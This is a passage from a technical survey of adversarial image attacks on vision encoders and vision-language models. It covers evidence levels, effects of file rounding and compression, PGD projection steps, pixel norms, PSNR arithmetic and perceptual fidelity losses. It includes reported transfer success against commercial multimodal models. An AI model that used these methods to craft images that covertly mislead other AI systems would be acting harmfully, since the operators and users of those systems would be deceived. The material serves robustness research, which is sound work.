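| Encoder | Evidence, 4 levels | Evidence, 16 levels | Evidence, 64 levels | Encoder's own score, 64 levels | Target in judge's top five, 64 levels |
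| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 2.0% |
| SigLIP | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 1.3% |
| FARE | 0.33 | 2.31 | 3.29 | 0.38 | 18.0% |
| TRADES | 0.37 | 2.87 | 4.30 | 0.32 | 21.3% |
| PMG | 0.39 | 3.07 | 4.90 | 0.32 | 26.3% |
| TeCoA | 0.28 | 2.97 | 4.98 | 0.32 | 26.7% |

No combination reached the reference, even at 64 levels, a quarter of the full colour range. The closest was TeCoA, which scored 5.24 in an earlier run of the same test on three encoders. The reference is uncertain by about 15%, because a second set of blends gave 4.65. With that lower figure, three of the 27 results from the two runs would pass, all at 64 levels on robust encoders. Yang and Zhou call those three undecided, and say the reference is not a threshold of practical usefulness. The difference between encoders is much more certain. At 16 levels, attacks on the robust encoders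 produced more than four times as much outside evidence as attacks on the original CLIP.

Running more optimisation steps usually did not increase outside evidence. Yang and Zhou's attack ran for 20 steps, and they also tried PGD with 100 steps on a separate set of images. Against the original CLIP at 64 levels, the longer attack raised the encoder's own score from 0.49 to 0.63, but outside evidence fell from 0.75 to 0.61. The 20-step attack gave the most outside evidence in five of the six combinations they compared. The exception was TeCoA at 16 levels, where PGD reached 3.46 and the 20-step attack reached 3.16.

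The encoder's own score carries some information within a single robust encoder. Yang and Zhou ranked the images once by how much the score rose and once by how much evidence the judge found, then measured the agreement with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The value of ρ was between 0.24 and 0.51 for FARE and TeCoA, but between −0.04 and 0 for the original CLIP. One plausible explanation, which Yang and Zhou did not test, is that the original CLIP responds to patterns that are meaningless to other models, whereas a robust encoder mostly does not, so the attack has to produce something that resembles the target.

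The score is an even worse guide when comparing encoders. In the three-encoder run, ranking the encoders by their own scores gave the exact reverse of ranking them by outside evidence. Yang and Zhou predicted the same reversal for six encoders, but the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (ρ = 0.03) because SigLIP came last on both. A defence that lowers an attack's similarity score may therefore make the attack's images more convincing to other models, as seems to have happened with TeCoA.

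Yang and Zhou sort claims about such attacks into five levels of evidence.

| Level | What it concerns | Suitable evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | What the attacker intended | A defined target class |
| L1 | Alignment in the attacked encoder | Its similarity to a fixed target |
| L2 | Recognition by other models | Independent judges, tested on real examples |
| L3 | Effects on downstream systems | Captions, answers or search results |
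| L4 | What people perceive | A human study planned in advance |

Passing one level does not imply passing another. The ImageBind images had excellent alignment and changed what the generator drew, but failed the test of independent recognition. An attacker who wants to mislead one system needs only the alignment and the changed output. Independent recognition matters for claims that the image now contains the target's meaning, and for predicting whether the attack will work on unknown models.

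The study measures only alignment and independent recognition. It has no downstream task or human test, so it cannot show whether a person would see the target in any of these images. It uses photos from 100 classes and one main attack. The encoders are finished models from different training runs, so the comparison does not prove that robust training caused the difference. A Vision Transformer used as a second judge gave the same ordering at 16 and 64 levels.

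The low evidence for plain CLIP also comes from attacking a single encoder. Shahgir and colleagues tested an existing attack that pulls an image towards a target photo in five encoders at once, with a budget of 16 levels. They measured how often models whose weights the attacker did not have gave captions close enough to the target's to count as successes. The rate was 31.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, 45.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 69.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A perturbation of this size can evidently work on outside models if the attacker optimises for several encoders.

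### Success has to survive the saved file

Attack software calculates in fractions of a colour level, which an ordinary image file cannot hold. If an attack raises a value from 128 to 128.4, the file will contain 128, while 128.6 becomes 129. Rounding erases every change smaller than half a level and alters most of the rest. *DMS* (2024) points out that some software drops the fraction instead. An increase from 128 to 128.9 is then lost, while a decrease from 128 to 127.9 becomes a change of a whole level, to 127.

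Rounding pixel values to whole levels matters most for small perturbations. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) describes how rounding can undo attacks on classifiers that stop just past the boundary between two classes, while making almost no difference to attacks with large changes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the Carlini–Wagner attack, rounds every image before counting successes. Where rounding weakens an attack, the paper repairs it by adjusting one pixel value at a time. Successes of encoder attacks with budgets of 1 or 2 levels should also be counted after rounding. PGD that starts from the clean image and moves in whole-level steps already produces whole-number pixel values, but an optimiser such as Adam, which Zhang and colleagues use, does not.

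Khanmohammadi and colleagues give a good example of how to check. They stored each attacked image with 8 bits per colour value, then had the model generate its full answer again from the stored image and compared it with the original answer. Of 12,000 items in the main test, 41 failed this comparison and were excluded. All 120,000 stored images from their attacks were within the budget of 8 levels, but 7,370 were identical to the clean file. In 328 of those cases the search had found nothing useful. In the other 7,042, about 6% of the total, it had found a perturbation that disappeared on rounding. A test on the unrounded numbers might have credited the attack with effects that the stored images did not have.

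Websites and apps often compress or resize saved images when people upload them. Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured how much of their attack's range remained after each of five simple operations. The range is how far the attack could push one confidence score up and down. The first column of figures below gives the median share of the range that remained, and the second gives the median share of the model's own answers that the operation itself corrupted.

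| Operation | Attack range remaining | Answers corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 68% | 16.4% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 48% | 17.2% |
| Blur | 71% | 10.5% |
| Reduction to 4 bits | 96% | 13.1% |
| Resize and crop | 78% | 7.5% |

Reduction to 4 bits does little to erase a change of 8 levels, probably because the clean values lie anywhere between the 16 values that 4 bits allow, which are 17 levels apart. A shift of 8 levels moves nearly half of the clean values over a rounding boundary, and each of those jumps by 17, so the average change survives. Rounding to 8 bits erases small changes because the clean values are already whole numbers.

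Other attacks are more fragile. *MissClick* (2026) attacks models that find the right place to click in a screenshot. For one such model, OS-Atlas, JPEG compression at quality 75 or a mild blur reduced the attack's success rate at causing a wrong click from 75% to below 21%. Neither study's attack accounted for the later processing. The size of the change also matters. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that compression often reversed small perturbations from the fast gradient sign method but not larger ones.

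Image preprocessing can also distort results. Attackers often rewrite the model's resizing and rescaling code so that they can compute gradients through it, and the rewritten code may not match the original. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found a mismatch of up to 0.144 for Molmo2, on images with values from 0 to 1. One attack that relied on the rewritten code moved the measure only from 0.754 to 0.744, which they attribute to the mismatch rather than to the model's robustness. They calculated every reported score with the official code.

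Zhang and colleagues saved their images as 8-bit PNG files, at a size the model would not resize, and say they did not test compression or rescaling. Their low perturbation budgets therefore measure how much an image must change to alter the model's answer when nothing modifies the file after the attack. The condition is stricter for video, because they altered only the frames the model would sample. A system that sampled at a different rate could pick unaltered frames.

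## Limiting the change with a pixel norm

The budgets quoted so far, such as 2, 4 or 8 levels, cap the change to each colour value separately. This limits one of several pixel norms, which are formulas that measure the size of a whole perturbation as a single number. The choice of norm determines which changes an attacker can make to the picture. It also affects measures such as PSNR, so two attacks with the same ε can change the picture by quite different amounts.

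### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The standard way to search within a norm is PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. With L as the quantity the attacker wants to raise (for example, minus the cosine similarity to the clean embedding), the update is

x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇L(x_old)) ).

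Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which replaces any image outside the allowed set with the nearest image inside it. For a cap on each value, one round works like this:

1. Encode the current image, compute L, and work backwards through the network to get the gradient, one number per colour value.
2. Move every value by α, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
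3. If a value is now more than ε from its clean value, bring it back to exactly ε away.
4. Clip anything below 0 or above 255 to the valid range.

If the budget is 8 levels, the step is 3 and the gradient always points towards a higher value, a value that starts at 128 goes to 131 and then 134. The next step would take it to 137, so the projection returns it to 136. A value that starts at 250 goes to 253 and then 256, which is within the budget but is not a valid colour, so clipping sets it to 255.

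The step size can limit the change more tightly than the budget does. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) use 50 steps of 4ε/50, so a pixel value can move a total of up to four times its budget, which leaves room to reverse direction. In their task-agnostic attacks, Pulfer and colleagues use 50 steps of 0.0004, or about a tenth of a level. If each step moves a value by that amount, no value can change by more than 5.1 levels, and their stated budget of 8 never takes effect.

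PGD is not guaranteed to find the best perturbation, but experiments suggest that it usually comes close. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images, on classifiers for handwritten digits and tiny photos. The end points lay far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, so it is stronger evidence than a failed one, which may only mean that the search was poor.

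### Four norms

For a perturbation δ with d colour values, the Lp norm is (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). L∞ is the limit as p grows, which equals the largest absolute change to any value, and L0 is the number of values changed.

| Norm | What it measures | What an attacker can do with it | Best step if the model were linear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L∞ | Largest change to any value | Shift every value by ε | Move every value by ε, following the gradient's sign |
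| L2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | Change everything slightly or a few values a lot | Move each value in proportion to its gradient |
| L1 | Sum of the absolute changes | Change a few values completely | Spend everything on the value with the largest gradient |
| L0 | Number of values changed | Change those values by any amount | Push the most useful values to an end of their range |

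L0 can count either changed pixels or changed colour values, of which each pixel has three. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* counts pixels, and treats a pixel as changed if any of its colour values differs.

*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives typical budgets for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photos with 3,072 colour values each, as 8/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. The L∞ budget lets every value change by up to 8 levels. The L2 budget allows a change of about 127 levels to one value, or about 2.3 levels to every value. The L1 budget allows 12 values to go from fully off to fully on, or all 3,072 to change by about one level.

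The same L2 budget also allows a larger change per value in a small image than in a large one. A budget of 0.5 allows an average change of 2.3 levels on a CIFAR-10 photo but only a third of a level on a 224 × 224 photo, which has 49 times as many values. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier et al., 2018) corrects for this by setting the Lp budget to ε∞ · d^(1/p), where d is the number of values in the image and ε∞ is the typical change per value. By that rule, an L∞ budget of 8/255 on a 224 × 224 photo is equivalent to an L2 budget of 12.2.

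The L1 norm also complicates projection. For L∞, projecting onto the budget and then clipping to the valid range gives the nearest allowed image, because both limits apply to each value separately. For L1, the same two steps can leave part of the budget unused. Suppose a picture has only two values, 0.9 and 0.5, the L1 budget is 0.4, and a gradient step would raise the values by 0.5 and 0.3. Projecting onto the budget reduces these changes to 0.3 and 0.1. The first value can rise only to 1, so clipping then cuts its change to 0.1, and the attack uses only 0.2 of its budget. Projecting onto both limits at once gives changes of 0.1 and 0.3, which use the full budget. Croce and Hein found that this exact projection improved nearly every L1 attack they tried, and concluded that earlier work had overestimated how well models resist such attacks.

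### From a norm to decibels

PSNR is 10·log₁₀(peak²/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error and the peak is the largest possible value. On a scale from 0 to 1 the peak is 1. If every value moves by exactly ε, the MSE is ε², so

PSNR = −20·log₁₀ ε.

| Change to every value (levels) | PSNR |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 48.1 dB |
| 2 | 42.1 dB |
| 4 | 36.1 dB |
| 8 | 30.1 dB |
| 16 | 24.0 dB |

Each doubling of the change lowers PSNR by 6 dB. These figures are the lowest PSNR that each L∞ budget permits, since an attack that leaves some of its budget unused gives a higher PSNR. *Beyond Classification* uses a budget of 3 levels, for which the minimum is 38.6 dB, and reports a PSNR of around 40 dB. Its root-mean-square change is therefore about 85% of the budget.

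For a given image size, PSNR and the L2 norm determine each other, since PSNR = 20·log₁₀(√d/‖δ‖₂). The L1 norm does not determine PSNR. On a CIFAR-10 photo, an L1 budget of 12 gives 24 dB if the attacker changes 12 channel values by their full range and 48 dB if the attacker spreads the change evenly over all of them.

Pulfer and colleagues define PSNR with a peak of 255 but describe pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. Taken literally, their target of 40 dB would need an MSE of 6.5, which is impossible when no value can change by more than 1. They presumably mean the usual definition, but anyone who applied the printed formula to pixels from 0 to 1 would get PSNR values 48.1 dB too high.

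This conversion matters most for attacks that limit both the pixel norm and PSNR. Pulfer and colleagues set ε = 8/255 in their task-agnostic attacks and also aim for a PSNR of 40 dB. *Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) attacks the same family of encoders, DINOv2, with the same ε and keeps PSNR at or above 40 dB. At 40 dB the root-mean-square change is 0.01, or 2.55 levels, so the mean squared error is 2.55² = 6.5. A value that changes by the full 8 levels has a squared error of 64, so at most 6.5/64, or about 10%, of the values can change that much, even if all the others stay unchanged.

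| PSNR floor | Root-mean-square change (levels) | Largest share of values that can move by 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45 dB | 1.43 | 3% |
| 40 dB | 2.55 | 10% |
| 35 dB | 4.53 | 32% |
| 30 dB | 8.06 | 100% |

In these experiments, the PSNR floor limits the change more tightly than ε does. An attack with ε = 8/255 and a 40 dB floor makes changes about as large on average as one with a budget of 3 levels, and less than a third as large as a full 8-level attack. Comparing it with an 8-level attack that has no floor is unfair to the method with the floor. If an attack meets the floor by scaling down a finished perturbation, even its largest changes can fall far below the stated ε. For example, scaling a root-mean-square change of 6 levels down to 2.55 reduces a change of 8 levels to 3.4.

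### What each norm buys the attacker

For a linear model, where a perturbation δ raises the objective by g·δ for a fixed gradient g, the attacker's gain under each norm has an exact formula. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that the best attack with an Lp budget of ε raises the objective by ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. An L2 attack of radius r gains r‖g‖₂, a sign attack of size ε gains ε‖g‖₁, and an L1 attack gains its budget times the largest absolute entry of g.

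Suppose the picture has four values and g = (5, 3, 1, 1). Then ‖g‖₁ = 10 and ‖g‖₂ = 6.

- A sign attack with ε = 1 moves each value by 1. It gains 10, and its squared error is 4.
- An L2 attack with the same squared error has radius 2 and moves the values by 1.67, 1, 0.33 and 0.33. It gains 12.
- An L1 attack with a budget of 4, the total change the sign attack made, puts everything on the first value. It gains 20, but its squared error is 16.

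The two attacks have the same squared error when r = ε√d, and the sign attack then gains a fraction ‖g‖₁/(√d·‖g‖₂) of what the L2 attack gains. This fraction is the mean absolute value of the gradient's entries divided by their root mean square, so it never exceeds 1. It is √(2/π), or about 80%, when the entries follow a Gaussian distribution, and smaller when the gradient is more uneven.

An L2 attack can match a sign attack's gain at a PSNR about 2 dB higher, so comparisons by PSNR favor attacks designed for L2. The ranking reverses when attacks are compared by their largest change to any pixel value. On a 224 × 224 photo with a Gaussian gradient, the largest change in an L2 attack is about 4.6 times the root mean square change. An L2 attack scaled down so that its largest change is 8 levels gains only about a quarter as much as a sign attack with the same limit.

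The same arithmetic helps in reading papers that limit both PSNR and the largest change to any value. The best linear attack at 40 dB has a root-mean-square change of 2.55 levels. If the gradient is Gaussian, only about 0.2% of the values would change by more than 8 levels, so a cap of 8 would trim roughly 250 of the 150,528 values and barely weaken the attack.

Real encoders are not linear, so these figures are a guide to what one small step achieves. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the linear term dominated in their experiments on classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that, for weights of a fixed average size, the harm from many small changes grows in proportion to the number of values. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this argument by noting that networks with more inputs normally start training with smaller weights, so the harm grows only with the square root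 of the number of values. Going from a 32 × 32 photo to a 224 × 224 one should therefore raise vulnerability about 7 times rather than 49 times. In the simplest version of their model, a sign attack on a 224 × 224 photo changes the output about 310 times as much as random noise of the same size typically does. Their proof covers untrained networks of designs older than Vision Transformers, though they found that the pattern persisted after training and weakened under strong regularisation, which penalises large gradients.

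### Capping an L1 attack

L1 attacks tend to make a few drastic changes, which seem hard to hide. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether the attacks need those changes. They kept the L1 budget fixed, capped how much each value could change, and tightened the cap from 64 levels to 2. An attack succeeded if it changed a label that the classifier had got right before the attack.

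For each attack, they then picked the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped success rate. The results below are for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, with an L1 budget of 20. A lower LPIPS distance means the two images are more similar.

| Attack | Cap (levels) | Success, uncapped | Success, capped | Median LPIPS, uncapped | Median LPIPS, capped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
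| APGD | 4 | 89.43% | 85.51% | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| SLIDE | 8 | 86.55% | 83.68% | 0.0098 | 0.0073 |
| FMN | 8 | 90.08% | 88.64% | 0.0041 | 0.0025 |

With APGD, a cap of 4 levels lowered attack success by about 4 points and cut the median LPIPS distance by 68%. DISTS, another learned image distance, fell from 0.0194 to 0.0074. Tightening the cap to 2 levels lowered success further, to 10.7 points below its level with no cap.

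Shirian and colleagues tested whether a capped attack looks gentler only because it uses less of its budget. For each successful capped image, they reran the uncapped attack on the same photo with the budget set to the capped image's total change. For APGD on ResNet-50, the median largest change was 117 levels without the cap and 4 levels with it. They also computed the effective support, ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², which equals k when the attack spreads its change evenly over k values. The cap raised it from 215 values to 1,770. At an equal total change, this eightfold rise means about one eighth of the squared error, or roughly 9 dB more PSNR.

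If the uncapped attack uses its full budget of 20, its PSNR is about 49 dB. That is higher than the PSNR from changing every pixel value by one level, yet the attack changes one value by 117. A high PSNR is therefore weak evidence that an attack leaves no obvious speck.

Attacks succeed far more often when they apply the cap during optimisation than when they apply it afterwards. Shirian and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16 levels. Projecting the perturbation inside the loop gave both APGD and FMN a success rate of about 92%. Trimming the finished perturbation gave APGD 47% and FMN 4%, because the optimiser could not move the lost change elsewhere. When a paper trims a finished perturbation and reports a low success rate, that rate reflects the trimming as much as the norm.

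The experiments also show that a search can fall well short of the best attack. On a Vision Transformer classifier, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images with no cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32 levels. The uncapped attack could have used any perturbation allowed under the cap, so its lower success rate came from the search. On ResNet-50, keeping the best of five runs raised uncapped success from 88.7% to 92.4%. Mądry and colleagues' finding that restarts hardly matter may therefore not carry over to L1.

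Across all 18 combinations of attack and ordinary classifier, a cap of 32 levels or less kept at least 95% of the attack's success. Results were less predictable on classifiers trained to resist attacks. On XCiT-S12, which was trained against L∞ attacks, APGD kept less than 95% of its success at every cap. None of these models is an image encoder like CLIP, and an attack on an embedding may need a different mix of large and small changes.

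Shirian and colleagues say that lower LPIPS and DISTS distances support a claim of lower measured distortion but do not directly establish that people would find the changes harder to detect. They did not test this with observers. Changes of at most 4 levels spread over nearly 2,000 values are probably less conspicuous than a jump of 117, at least on a plain background, but that is a guess from the size of the numbers.

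### What a norm bound covers

An L∞ bound of 8/255 guarantees that no colour value in the attacked image differs from the clean one by more than 8 levels. Anyone with both files can check this by subtraction, which is an advantage over a claim about appearance. A bound also makes a defence's guarantee precise. According to Mądry and colleagues, if a model's loss stays low for every perturbation in the allowed set, no allowed attack will fool the network. The guarantee does not cover perturbations outside that set. Mądry and colleagues chose L∞ as a natural stand-in for visual similarity and left fuller notions of similarity to future research.

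Norms measure appearance much less well. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) calls closeness in an Lp norm neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike, and *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) says that such norms do not correlate with human judgement. The reason is that Lp norms use only the sizes of the changes, and ignore where each change falls and whether it raises or lowers a pixel's value.

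Pixel norms don't depend on how the changes are arranged. On the plain grey wall, where every value is 128, an attacker could raise half of the pixels by 8 levels and lower the other half by 8. Scattered at random, these changes look like fine grain. Arranged differently, they could make the left half of the wall lighter than the right, with a straight edge down the middle, or write a word in letters 16 levels lighter than their background. All three patterns have the same L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms and give a PSNR of 30.1 dB. The norms also don't account for texture already in the photo, which can hide such a pattern.

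Pixel norms also treat equal changes in green and blue as the same size, although the eye is more sensitive to green. The usual formula for converting a picture to grey roughly follows the eye's sensitivity, weighting red at about 30%, green at 59% and blue at 11%. By that formula, adding 8 levels of green brightens a pixel by 4.7 levels, while adding 8 levels of blue brightens it by 0.9.

Norms can also be large for changes that people barely notice. Shifting an image of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel changes every value by the full 255 levels and gives a PSNR of 0 dB, but the result looks the same. Conversely, *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* points out that removing a few important edges or corners can change what people see while keeping the norm small.

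Finally, a pixel norm does not account for how the image is displayed. On a phone with 460 pixels per inch, a 224 × 224 image shown at its own resolution is about half an inch wide, and fine grain in it may be too small to see. If the same image is enlarged to the full height of a 1080-pixel monitor, each of its pixels is nearly five screen pixels wide, and the grain may become visible.

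## Fidelity losses: making visual similarity part of the objective

A pixel norm limits how far the colour values move, regardless of how the result looks. An attacker can instead add a fidelity loss to the attack's objective, a term that measures visual difference with a formula closer to human vision. This term keeps the picture close to the clean version while the rest of the objective moves the embedding away from the clean image's embedding, so the attacker has to trade visual similarity against the change in the embedding.

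### Three ways to set the trade-off

Let A be the damage an attack does, such as the distance it moves the embedding, and let D be the visual difference between the attacked image and the clean one. Published attacks combine the two in three ways:

- Most damage within a bound: maximize A, with D no larger than a fixed limit.
- Damage minus a weighted penalty: maximize A − λD, where the weight λ sets the price of visual change.
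- Least distortion that still succeeds: minimize D, with A at least t, the damage that counts as success.

PGD under an L∞ budget takes the first form, as do nearly all the encoder attacks described so far.

A toy encoder makes the differences easy to calculate. Suppose the attacker can change a photo in only one direction, by an amount δ, which moves the embedding by σδ. Here σ is the encoder's sensitivity to changes in that photo, not the connector's σ from earlier. Let the visual difference be D = δ².

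- Under a bound that caps δ at ε, the attacker uses all of it, so δ = ε.
- With a penalty, the attacker maximizes σδ − λδ². A little more change gains σ and costs 2λδ, and the two are equal at δ = σ/(2λ).
- For least distortion, the attacker stops as soon as σδ reaches t, at δ = t/σ.

The table applies these rules to three photos, with ε = 4, λ = 0.25 and t = 8. Each cell gives the size of the change, then the distance the embedding moves.

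| Sensitivity σ | Bound | Penalty | Least distortion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4, moves 4 | 2, moves 2 | 8, moves 8 |
| 2 | 4, moves 8 | 4, moves 8 | 4, moves 8 |
| 4 | 4, moves 16 | 8, moves 32 | 2, moves 8 |

The rules agree only on the middle photo. The bound fixes fidelity and lets success vary. Every photo changes by 4, and the embeddings move by 4 to 16. Least distortion fixes success and lets fidelity vary. The penalty fixes neither, and it changes the most sensitive photo most because each unit of change moves that photo's embedding furthest. That photo changes by 8, although a change of 2 would have moved its embedding by 8. An average visual difference can therefore hide a few badly altered images.

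For a single photo, the three forms are nearly interchangeable. If the encoder is linear and D is the squared pixel error, all three perturbations follow the gradient and differ only in length, and for any bound, some weight λ gives the same picture. The differences appear when an attacker uses one setting for many images.

Visible change can also differ when the attacker runs one method on several models. *VIP* (2025) describes an attack that hides a chosen region of a photo from vision-language models. The attack uses weighted loss terms with no fixed perturbation budget, and stops once the model no longer detects the object. The attacked images had an average SSIM above 0.85 against InstructBLIP and BLIP-2, but only above 0.75 against LLaVA.

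A bounded attack tends to use all the distortion it is allowed, even where less would be enough. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, give this as a reason to prefer a penalty when people should not be able to see the change. They also point out that two images at the same metric distance from the original can differ drastically in quality, so no single limit suits every picture.

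### Choosing the weight

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues had already turned the least-distortion problem into a weighted sum, because optimisers handle a sum much more easily than a condition such as "the label must change". Carlini and Wagner refined the idea in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They minimize

D(x, x + δ) + c·f(x + δ),

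where f is positive while the attack is failing and reaches zero when it succeeds. The weight c multiplies the attack term here, so a large c does the job of a small λ.

In the toy encoder, f is the shortfall t − σδ, or zero once σδ reaches t. The best δ is cσ/2, capped at t/σ, so the attack succeeds only if c is at least 2t/σ². For the three photos in the table, with t = 8, the smallest successful weights are 16, 4 and 1. A fourfold range in sensitivity becomes a sixteenfold range in weight, so one weight rarely suits a whole collection.

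Carlini and Wagner found that the choice of weight c affects the result, although in theory any weight above the minimum gives the same answer. They ran the attack on handwritten digits with weights from 0.01 to 100. Below 0.1 it rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but with more distortion than necessary. When the weight is large, the first gradient steps reduce f as fast as possible regardless of D, which leads the search to a worse solution. Carlini and Wagner therefore use the smallest weight that works, which they find with a modified binary search that lowers c after a success and raises it after a failure. The resulting distortion was within 5% of the lowest they could find with any weight for 70% of images, and within 30% for 98%. However, the search takes a lot of computation. Their comparison of objectives used 20 search rounds of 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000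 steps per image.

The gradient of the attack term also has to stay roughly the same size, or no constant weight will suit the whole run. For cross-entropy, a common choice, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the clean image and 2⁻¹ near the closest adversarial one. A weight large enough to start the attack is then about half a million times too large by the end. Objectives based on the gap between two logits, whose gradient changes far less, worked much better. The best objective gave about a third of the distortion of the worst.

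Untargeted attacks on an embedding should have a version of this problem, because the cosine objective has zero slope at the clean image. Suppose each unit of change turns the embedding by a constant angle of σ radians, so that the damage is 1 − cos(σδ). For small δ this is about σ²δ²/2, while the penalty is λδ², so small changes are worth making only if λ is below σ²/2. If λ is just above that value, the best perturbation is zero, but if λ is 10% below it, the best perturbation turns the embedding by 45 degrees. With that lower λ, the attack would leave a photo unchanged if the encoder were 6% less sensitive to it. The transition will be less abrupt in real encoders, but it is a good reason to distrust a single λ in an untargeted attack. Targeted attacks normally avoid the problem because their objective has a nonzero slope at the clean image.

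*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) avoids the search by adjusting the weight during the attack. Its method, ALMA, raises the weight on the attack term while the classifier still gives the right label and lowers it once the label changes, which keeps the image near the decision boundary while D shrinks. The weight fluctuated in early versions, and averaging each new weight with the old ones cut the L2 norm of the change to one digit from 2.13 to 1.71. A second setting makes the penalty steeper after ten steps with no success and little improvement.

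ALMA needs only the gradient of D, so it works with any distance that has one. Rony and colleagues tested L1, L2, CIEDE2000 (a standard formula for the difference between two colours) and LPIPS. The table gives their median distances on ImageNet, averaged over three classifiers. An attack succeeds if it changes the label the classifier predicts, and every attack in the table succeeded on at least 99.8% of images.

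| Distance | Search over weights: distance | Search: gradients per image | ALMA: distance | ALMA: gradients per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | 12.83 | 1,883 | 12.10 | 1,000 |
| L2 | 0.57 | 7,246 | 0.35 | 1,000 |
| CIEDE2000 | 1.39 | 5,632 | 0.63 | 1,000 |
| LPIPS | 0.0207 | 4,944 | 0.0113 | 1,000 |

ALMA is not always the best choice. An attack designed for L1 reached a distance of 7.58 with the same number of gradients, although it failed on 6% of images. On the small CIFAR-10 photos, the search over weights found a lower LPIPS distance than ALMA (0.0047 against 0.0060) but used nearly seven times the computation. On ImageNet, however, the search did very poorly on the two perceptual distances, so a large reported distance may only mean that the attacker chose the weights badly.

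Zhang, Li and colleagues used human observers to choose the weight in their attacks on programs that score image quality without an original for comparison. They ran the attack on each starting image with 32 weights, then showed 15 observers each result and the starting image, for one second apiece, and asked whether the two looked different. Among the results that observers failed to tell apart from the starting image 75% of the time, they kept the one that changed the program's score most. This ties the weight to what people see, but 192 finished images required 6,144 candidates. An automatic search was risky because a smaller weight did not always make the change less visible.

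### Colour distance

Pixel norms treat equal changes in red, green and blue as equally visible, a fault that the first family of fidelity losses corrects. In *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019) demonstrate the fault by adding noise of up to 15 levels to a bright green square, once in the green channel and once in the blue. The noise stands out in the green channel but seems to vanish in the blue.

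Their attack replaces the L2 norm with CIEDE2000. For each pixel, the formula converts both colours into lightness, chroma (roughly, how vivid the colour is) and hue, and computes

ΔE = √( (ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R ).

The divisors S_L, S_C and S_H and the correction R, which links chroma and hue, come from large studies of human colour judgements. As a rough guide, people cannot see the difference between two colours when ΔE is below 1, can see it on close inspection between 1 and 2, and notice it at a glance above 2. The fidelity loss is the square root of the sum of ΔE² over all pixels.

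Zhao and colleagues used colour difference in two ways. One attack puts it into the Carlini–Wagner objective. The other, PerC-AL, needs no weight to balance colour difference against fooling the classifier. If the image does not yet fool the classifier, PerC-AL takes a step towards fooling it, and otherwise it takes a step that reduces the colour difference. They ran both attacks on 1,000 photos with assigned target labels and compared them with two attacks that minimize the L2 norm. All four succeeded on every photo.

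| Attack | L2 norm | Largest change (levels) | Total colour difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.92 | 8.45 | 114.36 |
| Carlini–Wagner with colour loss | 1.22 | 15.57 | 67.79 |
| DDN (L2) | 0.82 | 7.62 | 111.65 |
| PerC-AL | 1.13 | 17.04 | 57.10 |

PerC-AL halved the colour difference while more than doubling the largest change to any RGB value. These larger changes tended to survive JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction better than those made by the L2 attacks.

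It is less clear whether anyone would see the improvement. The photos have 299 × 299 pixels, so totals of 111.65 and 57.10 correspond to a root-mean-square ΔE of 0.37 and 0.19 per pixel, both well below 1. Zhao and colleagues say that the difference may be slight when the perturbations are small, and that the method matters more when the attacker wants the classifier to be confidently wrong. With a large required margin, the per-pixel figures were 0.80 for DDN and 0.39 for PerC-AL. They judged the PerC images more acceptable by eye but did not run a test with observers.

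The colour figures also need some caution, because Rony and colleagues found mistakes in the released code's CIEDE2000 formula that produced wrong values and wrong gradients. On their corrected measure, PerC-AL's distance on ImageNet was 3.42, more than five times ALMA's. The RGB columns in the table do not depend on that code, so the finding that colour-guided attacks make larger pixel changes still holds, but the size of the reduction in colour difference is less certain.

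The method hides changes well in vivid colours, but Zhao and colleagues concede that it hides them poorly in smooth areas with little colour, such as a grey wall or an overcast sky. Correct code would not remove this weakness. The loss also adds up the change at each pixel separately, so like a pixel norm it gives the same total whether the changes form fine grain or spell out a word.

### A neural network as the measure

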